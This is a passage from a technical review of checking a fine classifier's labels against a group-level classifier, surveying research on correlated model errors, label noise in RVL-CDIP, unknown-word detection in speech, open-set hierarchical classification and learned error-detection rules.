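| Qwen3-VL-32B, plants | 57.4% | 23.4% | 71% |
| BioCLIP 2, plants | 4.7% | 57.4% | 8% |

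BioCLIP 2, a model specialised in organisms, named the plant species correctly for 95% of the images, yet at least 92% of the flags would fall on correct names. The high ceiling for Qwen3-VL-32B is less impressive because 57% of all its labels were wrong. The results are most encouraging for GPT-4o on birds, where a flag would at best raise the chance of an error from 13% to 71%.

These ceilings apply to a check that uses all levels at once. A check against a single well-chosen level would produce fewer false flags. GPT-4o's figures are also a poor guide to what the best systems can do now, because the model dates from 2024 and much stronger ones have appeared since.

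For open-source models, Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the language part of the model. Simple classifiers trained on the visual features could still separate the groups, and including the complete hierarchy in the question did little to help. This suggests using a small group classifier trained on the visual features instead of asking the model a second question. That might produce fewer false flags, but both labels would still be based on the same visual features.

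Li and colleagues found that a model can get a plant's group wrong even when it can name the group from the species alone. They trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to write out a plant's full classification. Among the images whose species it got right, it got every level right in 79.14% of cases. This rose to 99.52% when they put the true species in the prompt. An operator could similarly remove most false flags by showing the model its own species label before asking for the group. But the model would presumably derive the group from a wrong species just as readily, so the check would find almost no errors.

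The same paper shows what can happen when a group classifier is given inputs unlike its training data. After training only on plants, one version of the model began every classification with "Plantae", the plant kingdom, even for animals. On animal pictures, its species accuracy fell slightly, from 41.78% to 38.47%, but the share with every level right fell from 19.87% to 4.33%. At least 34% of the animal pictures therefore had the right species but a wrong group, and a check against all levels would have flagged them all.

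### Errors learned from the training labels

Two classifiers that learn from the same wrong labels are likely to share errors, and wrong labels can be very common. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for document classifiers, contains 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and budget. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that a review of every label, which took seven student volunteers about two years, found errors in about 10.5% of the labels, including 31% of those in the "letter" category.

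Most of the labeling errors are between a few pairs of categories. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category, 3,253 were memos, and of the 2,129 "invoices" they moved, 1,846 were budgets. A classifier learns such errors as if they were part of the task, instead of averaging them out as it could random ones.

One shared error involves a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It fits none of the 16 categories, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels. All of them classified all 54 copies in the test set as advertisements, including 11 with other labels, so comparing these classifiers could not have flagged any of the pages.

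They also tested whether software could have found the wrong labels without the reviewers. Confident learning looks for labels that contradict a trained model's probabilities. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the test labels that the reviewers had marked as wrong or doubtful, depending on which of eleven models it used. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the questionable labels. On the rest of these pages, the models predicted the same questionable label as the dataset.

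This test compares models with labels, but it is also relevant to fine and group classifiers. Developers usually get the group labels for training by looking up the fine labels in the table. If a wrong fine label belongs to the wrong group, the group label is wrong too, and both classifiers learn the same mistake. If it belongs to the right group, the group label is still correct, but the group classifier can't expose the error. Of the 15,366 labels that the reviewers corrected, 6,690 were swaps between letters and memos or between budgets and invoices. With one group for correspondence and another for financial documents, the group classifier couldn't expose any of these swaps.

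Classifiers can also rely on the same misleading cues. Most pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only these codes chose the right category 69% of the time. A fine and a group classifier that both rely on the codes could easily make the same mistake on a page with an unusual code. Giving the two classifiers different kinds of input may help. On documents from other sources, models that used only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy, while models that used the text lost 3 to 4. A group classifier that uses the text might therefore correctly classify many pages that an image-based fine classifier gets wrong, although Larson and Leach did not test such a pair.

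*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* cites similar evidence for photographs from earlier work, in which independently trained image models shared far more errors than their accuracy would predict. It also cites findings that different training data and objectives make errors more diverse, but that much of this diversity disappears when developers fine-tune the models for a particular task.

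### Correlated errors among language models

Researchers now have much more data on shared errors because hundreds of language models have answered the same test questions. The important quantity for the consistency check is s, the chance that the second model repeats the first one's error. It equals the probability that the second model is also wrong, multiplied by the probability that the two answers match when both are wrong.

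In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

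Random picking is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the measured rate of shared errors, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. But neither point makes it easier to find errors by comparing two models, because a tempting wrong answer still leads them to agree.

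When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or were built on the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. Some pairs matched for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

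Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes accuracy into account. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure asks how much they agree beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For each question, the observed agreement multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. On the resulting measure, 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

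Suppose κ is computed from the models' answers rather than their probabilities. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them. If they agree on 90%, κ is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46, because the raw agreement is about 9 points above the expected level out of a possible 19.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

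In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k−1)φ) independent judges. The nine models are therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and two models with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.44.

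Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. It also found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families, unlike Kim and colleagues. Two models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 by the measures least affected by extreme values. Asking one model again cannot remove errors that are tied to the question in this way.

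### Using one model to check another

To see roughly how much these correlations matter, suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the second model would repeat 7% of the first model's errors, and comparing their answers would expose the other 93%. With an error correlation of 0.39, the second model would be wrong on 51% of the questions the first gets wrong. If their wrong answers then matched 60% of the time, it would repeat 31% of the first model's errors, and the comparison would expose 69%. The correlation and the match rate come from different tasks, so the result only indicates the approximate size of the effect.

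The comparison would still find most errors, so it is worth doing. The greater danger is treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of another model. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the grading model, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever both models gave it. It also underrated more accurate models, because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever the grading model was wrong.

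Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when the grader judged free-text answers. They compared the scores that nine judges gave to 39 models with the similarity between judge and model. The average correlation was 0.84, and after they controlled for the accuracy of the graded model it remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish cause.

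A second model is meant to catch the confident errors that the confidence baseline misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with Jev, the commercial classifier from Joy's experiments, on grading texts against written criteria. General language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even though Jev is a different kind of model, and sending cases from one to the other brought only small gains. The results can't show how much of this overlap in errors came from shared training and how much from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders.

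A less accurate second model can sometimes help more than another leading one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and that adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.83. However, the larger panel did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

None of these studies of language models paired a classifier of specific labels with a classifier of groups, so their figures cannot be used to estimate s for a given system. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against true labels, and the same advice applies to each pair of fine and coarse classifiers. The labeled sample has to be fairly large, because only cross-group errors help estimate s. If 4% of inputs are cross-group errors, a random sample of 500 inputs contains about 20 of them, which is enough to distinguish an s of 0.25 from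 0.75 but not from 0.4.

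## Experiments with words and faces the system had never seen

The idea of comparing a general classifier with more specific ones comes from research on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Novelty Detection* (Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues, 2008) defined incongruent events as inputs that a general classifier accepts but the more specific ones reject. If a system knows only Afghans, beagles and collies, a photograph of a pointer should be one, because the dog classifier gives it a high probability while every breed classifier gives it a low one. Most earlier methods looked for inputs that fit none of the known classes, which include noise as well as new breeds. Weinshall, Zweig and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond novelty detection*, later applied the same idea to new sounds and new patterns of motion in video.

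### Classes and parts

The definition covers two kinds of hierarchy. In the first, class membership, a dog is an Afghan, a beagle or a collie. The system then has two estimates of the probability that a picture shows a dog. One, Q(dog), comes from a classifier trained on dogs and other things without breed labels. The other is the sum of the breed probabilities. The picture is incongruent if

Q(dog) ≫ Q(Afghan) + Q(beagle) + Q(collie),

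where ≫ means "is much larger than".

In the second kind, part membership, a dog has a head, legs and a tail. Here the parts are the more general concepts, because many things with legs are not dogs. The system multiplies the probabilities of the parts, which treats them as independent, and the picture is incongruent if

Q(head) · Q(legs) · Q(tail) ≫ Q(dog).

If the part detectors give 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, their product is 0.77. If the dog classifier gives only 0.05, the mismatch suggests that all the parts are present but don't make up a normal dog. Weinshall and colleagues give the example of a donkey with a cat's tail.

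They list four possible outcomes:

| Specific classifiers | General classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | Noise, or something entirely new |
| Reject | Accept | Incongruent event |
| Accept | Reject | The models are wrong |
| Accept | Accept | Familiar input |

The consistency check is a case of class membership, but a single flag can fit more than one row. Suppose the fine classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9 and the group classifier gives "truck" 0.9. For the group "truck", the general classifier accepts the picture and the specific labels reject it, so it may show a new kind of truck. For the group "dog", a specific label accepts the picture and the general classifier rejects it, so one of the models is wrong. Any flag on which both classifiers are confident can be read in both ways, because each classifier's probabilities add up to 1.

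The check can also miss the inputs that Weinshall and colleagues wanted to find. An ordinary fine classifier divides all its probability among the labels it was trained on. If it is shown a pointer, and that breed is not among its labels, it will probably choose another breed of dog. The group classifier will also choose "dog", so the check will not flag the input. To detect new breeds reliably, the fine classifier must be able to reject every label on its list.

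### Unknown words

Speech is a natural case of part membership, since words consist of speech sounds, or phonemes. A recognizer with a fixed vocabulary can't output a word outside it, so it substitutes known words that sound similar. In an example from *Posterior-based Out of Vocabulary Word Detection in Telephone Speech* (Kombrink, Burget and colleagues, 2009), the recognizer transcribed the second half of "Belgium" as "them".

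Weinshall and colleagues report an experiment on 2.5 hours of recordings from the Wall Street Journal corpus. *Combination of strongly and weakly constrained recognizers for reliable detection of OOVs* (Burget, Schwarz and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment in more detail. To create unknown words, the researchers limited the vocabulary to the 4,968 most frequent words. They compared two recognizers. The constrained one had to find a plausible sequence of known words, while the unconstrained one labeled phonemes from short stretches of sound without using a vocabulary. At each moment, both gave a probability for every phoneme. A small neural network used both sets of probabilities to estimate whether that moment belonged to an unknown word.

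At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, the best version missed about 11% of the unknown words and wrongly flagged about 11% of everything else. Kombrink and colleagues report an equal error rate of 18.62% for the best confidence measure that used only the constrained recognizer. The second recognizer therefore seems to have added useful information, but some of the improvement may have come from the neural network, which was trained on labeled examples of unknown words.

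The share of flags that are correct depends on how common unknown words are, as well as on the equal error rate. After the cut, unknown words took up 13.5% of the time in the Wall Street Journal data. If their share of the words was similar, about 56% of the flags would have been correct. Kombrink and colleagues found that unknown words made up only 1.52% of one set of telephone speech when the vocabulary had 38,385 words. With the same error rates, about 11% of the flags there would be correct.

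### Unfamiliar faces and voices

The second experiment in the 2008 paper used class membership. The general categories were "face" and "speech", and the specific classes were individual people. Seventeen people walked towards a wearable device with cameras and microphones and read the same text aloud. Weinshall and colleagues chose six as a trusted group and treated the other eleven as unknown.

They first tried a separate model of each specific class, which would reject anything unlike its own examples, but the results were mediocre. They then trained a support vector machine, which places a boundary between two sets of examples, for each of the fifteen pairs among the six trusted people. For a new video frame, the person who won the most pairwise comparisons became the candidate. The system then averaged the margins, or distances from the boundary, of the classifiers that had chosen this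 person, and treated the face as unknown if the average was below a threshold. A stranger is likely to fall near the boundaries because nothing in training placed that face clearly on one side.

The paper's result curves show that this method was substantially better than separate one-class models for both faces and voices, and that combining the two improved results further.

This is limited evidence for comparing classifiers, because the test included only eleven unknown people and video frames of the same person are far from independent. Every test recording also contained a real face and a real voice, so the general classifier had nothing to reject. The decision therefore depended on the margin of the specific classifiers, which makes the method similar to the confidence baseline. A trusted person in poor light could also produce a small margin, and the system would then treat that person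 as a stranger.

### Novel input or ordinary mistake

Weinshall and colleagues say that their comparison of recognizers also finds ordinary recognition errors, which is the use that matters for the consistency check. The output contains a wrong word whether the speaker says a word outside the vocabulary or the recognizer confuses one known word with another. If the speaker says "Belgium", which isn't in the vocabulary, and the output contains "them", some of the phonemes won't match the sound. The unconstrained recognizer can expose the mismatch in either case, but you can't tell from the mismatch whether the right word was in the vocabulary.

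The Wall Street Journal data were a poor test of whether a system could tell unknown words from misrecognized known words, because unknown words took up 13.5% of the time and misrecognized known words only 3.6%. If a detector had flagged every misrecognition and nothing else, 79% of the speech it flagged would have been unknown words, even if it could not distinguish the two. Kombrink and colleagues next studied telephone conversations, using a vocabulary of 2,860 words. Misrecognized known words took up more of the time there than unknown words did, so only 29% of the speech flagged by the same detector would have been unknown words.

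For these conversations, Kombrink and colleagues trained a network to sort the recognizer's output into four classes:

| Class | Share of time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 17.6% | 94% | 91% |
| Correctly recognized word | 53.2% | 77% | 91% |
| Misrecognized known word | 20.6% | 52% | 45% |
| Unknown word | 8.6% | 61% | 21% |

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each class. The network assigned only 21% of the unknown words to the right class, although a lower threshold would have found more and also raised more false alarms. Learning the two kinds of misrecognition as separate classes reduced the equal error rate for unknown words from 27.60% to 21.73%, while the rate for misrecognitions in general hardly changed. But the network needed labeled examples of both kinds, which a simple disagreement flag doesn't provide.

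The distinction matters because the two errors need different fixes. If a beagle has the label "pickup", a reviewer can choose the right label from the list. If the picture shows a pointer and "pointer" isn't on the list, someone has to add it. The flag is correct in both cases, since the fine label is wrong, but retraining on more pictures of beagles wouldn't help the system label the pointer correctly.

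In *Out-of-vocabulary word detection and beyond*, Kombrink, Hannemann and Burget (2010) conclude that detecting incongruence is necessary but not sufficient. In one of their examples, the speech recognizer turned "sort of a blueish medium" into "sort of evolution you". A flag on "evolution" wouldn't show where the unknown word began or ended. They preferred a hybrid recognizer that could output a string of sounds wherever no known word fitted. Another program then converted the sounds into a spelling. If the result was already in the vocabulary, the flag was probably a false alarm. They also searched for other occurrences of the same sounds and found roughly 60% of the repeated unknown words in telephone calls. A recurring word is more likely to be worth adding to the vocabulary.

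Some later speech recognizers are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. Zhang, Povey and Khudanpur (2020), in *OOV Recovery with Efficient 2nd Pass Decoding and Open-Vocabulary Word-Level RNNLM Rescoring*, note that recognizers that build words from letters or word fragments can write words they have never encountered, though at the time this worked well for English only with large amounts of training data. An image classifier with a fixed list of species has no such fragments to combine, so it still cannot name a species outside its list.

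### Answering with a broader label

A classifier that can't identify a dog's breed can still label it "dog". *Fine-Grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that makes a separate decision at each branch of the label tree. The network follows the path to the most likely specific label, but stops at a broader one if its confidence falls below a threshold. For an unfamiliar image, the correct label is the closest group in the tree.

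On a subset of ImageNet, the system gave the right answer for 73% of unfamiliar images and 74% of familiar ones. Without the option to stop, its accuracy on familiar images was about 83%, so the ability to handle new classes lowered that accuracy by about 9 points. Many of the additional errors were still useful answers, because the system had replaced a specific label with a correct broader one.

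New classes that resemble known ones were much harder to detect. One scoring method ranked a randomly chosen image from a distant new class as less familiar than a randomly chosen known image 97% of the time, but only 79% of the time for closely related classes. The advantage over the confidence baseline depended on the number of classes. On the subset, the hierarchical method scored 94% overall and the baseline 90%, but on the full ImageNet classes the main versions scored about 78%, no better than the baseline. A simpler two-level tree raised this to almost 80%.

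*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) came closer to the consistency check by training a separate network for each level of the hierarchy. The coarse networks placed unfamiliar images in the right group more often than the finest network did when its probabilities were summed by group, by 67.3% to 50.3% on aircraft and 76.5% to 73.6% on biological species. The two methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 17% of the unfamiliar aircraft images. But both methods chose the right group for at least half of the unfamiliar species images, and comparing their choices would not have flagged those images.

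To find such cases, ProHOC also measures how uncertain the finer network is within the group. Let S be the total probability that this network gives to the known breeds of dog, and let H be the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. Entropy is a measure of spread that is zero when one breed has all the probability. The system computes

s = H + (1 − S)

and then, assuming that the image shows a dog,

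P(unfamiliar breed) = s / (s + S).

If the finer network assigns 0.90 to beagle, 0.08 to pug and 0.02 to pickup, the probability that the breed is unfamiliar is about 24%. If it assigns 0.40 to beagle, 0.35 to pug and 0.25 to pickup, the probability is about 56%, although "beagle" is still the top label and the groups still agree. A blurred photograph of an ordinary beagle could produce the same scores.

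Wallin and colleagues compared the method with Linderman and colleagues' on the species images. The distance in the last column is the average number of steps in the tree between the answer and the right label:

| Method | Known species right | Unfamiliar species right | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest network alone | 72.4% | 0% | 1.54 |
| Linderman and colleagues | 68.1% | 8.4% | 1.28 |
| ProHOC | 57.7% | 35.6% | 0.94 |

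The 8.4% is far below the 73% that Linderman and colleagues reported in their own test, perhaps partly because 15 of the 17 classes they held out were only distantly related to the known ones. ProHOC did better on unfamiliar species but lost almost 15 points on known ones.

Some of that loss is deliberate. If the network would otherwise give a familiar image the wrong specific label, Wallin and colleagues prefer that it answer "unfamiliar", because a broader label is closer to the truth. One of their measures counts this as a success. This is a sensible way to avoid bad labels, but an "unfamiliar" answer then needs further checks before it can serve as evidence of a new species.

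The problem remains in a follow-up by the same researchers. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) added unlabeled images of known and unknown species to the training data. With 20 labeled images per known species, the average distance was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on all the labels but no unlabeled images. But the unknown species in the test also appeared in the unlabeled training images, so they were not entirely new to the system.

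Wallin and colleagues found that a fully trained ProHOC model's confidence in a specific label was a good guide to whether the label was right, but its confidence in an "unfamiliar" answer was not. In 39.9% of the cases where it gave an "unfamiliar" answer, the right label was exactly one level further down the tree. An example of such an error would be calling a familiar species a new member of its own genus. They leave the problem of telling unknown inputs from uncertain known ones to future work.

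## Experiments that use disagreement to find errors on known classes

If every input belongs to a class that the fine classifier knows, and the label hierarchy is correct, a disagreement means that at least one of the two predicted labels is wrong. Experiments on such inputs usually combine the consistency check with predictions from other networks, or with patterns in the fine classifier's probabilities, and use labeled examples to learn which of these signals correlate with errors.

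### Learning rules about a network's errors

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, studied networks that give every picture both a fine label and a group label. They learned rules about when each label is likely to be wrong, without giving the learning program a label hierarchy. A rule for the label y has the form

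error_y(x) ← f(x) = y and (c₁(x) or c₂(x) or …).

In words, a label y that the network assigns is probably wrong if at least one of the conditions c₁, c₂ and so on holds. The conditions are all predictions, and some are the same network's labels at the other level. For example, a rule for a type of tank can use the group label "self-propelled artillery". A second, less accurate network supplies more conditions at both levels, and the rest come from separate binary classifiers that each detect a single label.

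One of the datasets contains military vehicles, including the T-14, a Russian tank. Suppose the network labels 100 training pictures "T-14" and 30 of these labels are wrong. The numbers in this example are made up, but the procedure is the real one. The program builds the rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition that flags the fewest extra pictures for each extra error it finds:

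| Condition added | Newly flagged | Of these, wrong | F1 of the rule so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group label is "self-propelled artillery" | 10 | 9 | 45% |
| The second network's label is "T-90" | 20 | 14 | 77% |
| The yes-or-no classifier for "T-72" answers yes | 25 | 5 | 66% |

F1 is a common way to combine precision and recall into one number. Here it equals

F1 = 2 × (wrong labels flagged) / (labels flagged + all wrong labels).

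The program continues until no remaining condition finds a new error, then returns to the set of conditions with the highest F1. In the example, that set is the first two conditions, so the finished rule is that a "T-14" label is probably wrong if the group label is "self-propelled artillery" or the second network's label is "T-90". The rule flags 30 pictures, 23 of which are mislabeled, and its precision and recall are both 77%. The contradiction between levels revealed only nine of those errors.

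The simple check can't show which of two contradictory labels is wrong, but learned rules sometimes can. The program learns separate rules for "T-14" and "self-propelled artillery". If the fine label is usually right when the two occur together, the program will tend to include this condition in the rule for "self-propelled artillery" but not in the rule for "T-14". This could have helped with Joy's request about an electricity bill, where the intent was right and the domain "utility" was defensible. However, learning the rules requires true labels, which the simple check doesn't need.

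Maximizing F1 can also produce many flags. Adding a condition raises F1 whenever the share of errors among the newly flagged pictures is more than half the current F1. If F1 is 60%, for example, adding a condition raises it even when only 31% of the newly flagged pictures are errors. This may be reasonable if missed errors are serious, but F1 is a poor objective for a team that can review only a few pictures.

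### Recovering the hierarchy

The learned rules also contain information about the hierarchy. If "self-propelled artillery" appears as a condition in the rule for "T-14", the program has in effect learned that a T-14 does not belong to that group. Kricheli and colleagues collected all such pairs into a list of forbidden combinations and compared it with the true hierarchy. They report recovering most of the true constraints.

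This method can learn a constraint only if the network breaks it in the training data. If the network never labels a picture both "T-14" and "self-propelled artillery", including that combination in the program would not help find errors. The program may also omit a real constraint because other conditions already flag the same pictures. If "T-14" labels are very often wrong even when the group label is "tank", the program may wrongly list "tank" as a sign of error, although every T-14 is a tank. An operator should therefore read the recovered table before using it for a consistency check.

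Kricheli and colleagues also retrained the networks with the recovered constraints. Fine-label accuracy rose on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 8.1 percentage points, which suggests that the constraints were mostly sound.

To test the method under noise, they removed some fine classes from the training labels, relabeled the affected pictures with the remaining classes, and retrained everything from scratch. Error detection and constraint recovery both got gradually worse as they removed more classes. The gradual decline is encouraging for a system with an incomplete list of labels, but it is less informative about concentrated labeling mistakes like those Larson and Leach found in RVL-CDIP.

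### How much the hierarchy contributed

The three datasets were the military vehicles, a 50-class subset of ImageNet and a 36-class subset of OpenImages, another large photo collection. Kricheli and colleagues compared their rules with an earlier rule learner, which maximizes the precision of each label instead of F1, and with a neural network trained to predict errors directly. A picture counts as an error if either of its labels is wrong. The last column of the table gives the F1 from flagging every picture, as a range because the published accuracies don't show exactly how many pictures have at least one wrong label.

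| Dataset | Neural error detector | Earlier rule learner | New rules | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% | 63–70% |
| ImageNet subset | 69.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% | 25–27% |
| OpenImages subset | 63.7% | 46.5% | 65.8% | 59–62% |

The new rules have the highest F1 on all three datasets. On the OpenImages subset, however, they score only a few points higher than flagging everything (last column), and the earlier rule learner scores lower than flagging everything.

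Kricheli and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct cases left unflagged. The new rules scored 84.1% on the vehicles, 84.3% on the ImageNet subset and 66.6% on the OpenImages subset. Balanced accuracy, F1 and the error rate together determine precision and recall, if all the figures describe the same network. The flags did very well on the ImageNet subset, with a precision of about 87% and a recall of about 70%. On the OpenImages subset, the rules flagged more than half of all pictures, and about 58% of the flagged pictures contained an error, compared with 42–45% of all pictures.

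The simple consistency check could not have produced these results. The paper gives the number of test pictures on which the two labels contradicted each other, and the other counts follow from the accuracies:

| Dataset | Pictures | Wrong fine labels | Wrong group labels | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,621 | 740 | 369 | 126 |
| ImageNet subset | 2,100 | 299 | 136 | 25 |
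| OpenImages subset | 12,002 | 5,079 | 1,182 | 362 |

Even if every contradiction marked a wrong fine label, the check's recall would be at most 17% on the vehicles, 8% on the ImageNet subset and 7% on the OpenImages subset. The learned rules flagged roughly 250 pictures in the ImageNet subset, about ten times the number of contradictions, so around nine in ten flags came from the additional classifiers. Because those classifiers also choose among specific labels, they can expose within-group errors.

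The same counts give a lower limit for s, the chance that the group label repeats a cross-group error. On the ImageNet subset, the group label was wrong for 136 pictures, but only 25 pictures had contradictory labels, so both labels gave the same wrong group on at least 111 pictures. The check flagged at most 25 cross-group errors, so at least 111/(111 + 25), or 82%, of these errors went unflagged. The minimum is 66% for the vehicles and 69% for the OpenImages subset.

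These measured values are very high, probably because one network produced both labels. They are close to the s of 0.75 in the unfavorable version of the worked example. A separately trained group classifier might do much better, but the experiment did not test a consistency check with one.

It also did not include the confidence baseline. The neural error detector is a reasonable comparison, but it is a single network, while the rules use the predictions of several, so part of their advantage could come from having more classifiers. The program also learned its rules from the same pictures used to train the networks, on which the networks made fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes than they would on new pictures.

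### When a rule can improve the labels

A rule that finds errors well may not make it possible to correct them. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) work out what happens when a system deletes the labels that meet a condition. They measure the quality of the remaining labels, not of the flags. The precision of the label "T-14" is the share of pictures with that label that show a T-14, and its recall is the share of all T-14s that receive the label.

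Let q be the share of "T-14" labels that meet the condition, e the error rate among all "T-14" labels, and e_c the error rate among those that meet the condition. Deleting the flagged labels then changes the label's precision by

q/(1−q) × (e_c − e).

In the example above, q is 0.30, e is 0.30 and e_c is 23/30, so precision rises by 20 points. Counting gives the same result, since the network began with 70 correct labels out of 100 and has 63 out of 70, or 90%, after the deletion. The formula doesn't assume independence. It shows that deletion improves precision exactly when flagged labels are wrong more often than the average "T-14" label, which is a weak condition.

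Recall, however, can only stay the same or fall. The rule deleted seven correct "T-14" labels, so if the collection contains 100 T-14s, the share the system finds drops from 70% to 63%. If people review the flags instead, they spend some time on those seven cases but keep the correct labels.

The rule is good at finding errors, but it doesn't help with relabeling, which is harder. Suppose the 23 mislabeled pictures show four other vehicles, with at most six pictures of any one kind. The label "T-14" is wrong for 77% of the 30 flagged pictures, but it is still the most likely single label because the other seven do show a T-14. Changing all 30 labels to any other vehicle would leave at most six correct.

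Shakarian and colleagues also prove that relabeling all the flagged pictures as "T-90" lowers that label's precision if the share of them that show a T-90 is smaller than the share among pictures already labeled "T-90". Total accuracy could still rise if more of the flagged pictures show a T-90 than a T-14. In their group's earlier experiments, relabeling increased recall in forecasts of metal price spikes but worked less well for classifying movement paths into five classes.

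They also suggest that logical contradictions should remain signs of error when conditions change, because contradictory labels cannot both be right in any environment. A contradiction does always show that at least one of the two labels is wrong, but it is not necessarily evidence against the fine label. In the worked example, suppose the group classifier repeats every cross-group error the fine classifier makes and is wrong on 2% of the other inputs. A flagged fine label would then be wrong 16.7% of the time, compared with 20% for all fine labels, so the contradiction would be slight evidence that the fine label is right.

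One way to recover the lost labels is to use several classifiers, so that when a rule rejects one classifier's label, another can supply its own. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues tested this in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025), using simulated aerial pictures with four types of object. They trained six detectors, each on pictures from one kind of weather, and tested them on 15 sets with mixed weather. Their program first removed the labels that the learned rules rejected. It then chose which detector to use for which type of object, to keep as many labels as possible while limiting the number of objects with conflicting labels.

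Averaged over the test sets, F1 was about 13.6% higher in relative terms than for the best single detector. It rose from 0.45 to 0.57 on one set but only from 0.57 to 0.58 on another. To match the detectors' outputs, the experiment used the objects' true positions, which an operator in a new place would not have. It compared labels at only one level, so it supports using disagreement between models but doesn't test a hierarchy.

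The comparison with simple voting is less clear. In the 2025 experiment, majority voting did much worse than the best single detector. In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), a follow-up with different detectors, Leiva, Ma and colleagues found that their method and the best form of voting were within 0.005 of each other in F1 on ordinary data. The follow-up did make the rules easier to build by replacing handwritten conditions, such as whether a pedestrian is standing on a street, with the distance between a new object's features and those of training examples. The resulting rules came within 0.002 of the handwritten ones in F1.

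All these methods can fail if an attacker designs inputs that make both classifiers agree on a wrong answer.

### Predicting errors from one classifier's probabilities

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, also look for cross-group errors, but without a group classifier. An ordinary fine classifier produces a list of class probabilities, and a second program uses only this list to predict whether the top label is wrong. If it predicts an error, a third program uses the same list to predict whether the error crosses groups, such as labeling a cat as a dog. If so, the system switches to the most likely label in the other group. Otherwise it keeps the original label, even if it predicts a within-group error.

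Both added programs are gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees. They learn from examples with true labels, so they can pick up patterns that a fixed rule would miss. For instance, they might learn that a probability of 0.6 for one cat breed is less reliable when most of the remaining probability goes to dogs, which summing the probabilities by group cannot flag.

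The trees never receive the image, so they must treat a misleading photograph and a clear picture of a Persian cat alike if the two produce the same probabilities. A separate group classifier works from the image and could disagree. The trees are therefore closer to a refined confidence baseline than to a second check.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the system on 18,500 web pictures of cat and dog breeds, 1,512 pictures of skin lesions, and a collection of prostate tissue images. The two groups in the medical data were benign and malignant.

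| Images | Fine accuracy before | Fine accuracy after | Cross-group errors before | Cross-group errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 76.9% | 77.6% | 1,843 | 1,702 |
| Skin lesions | 79.2% | 83.5% | 220 | 145 |
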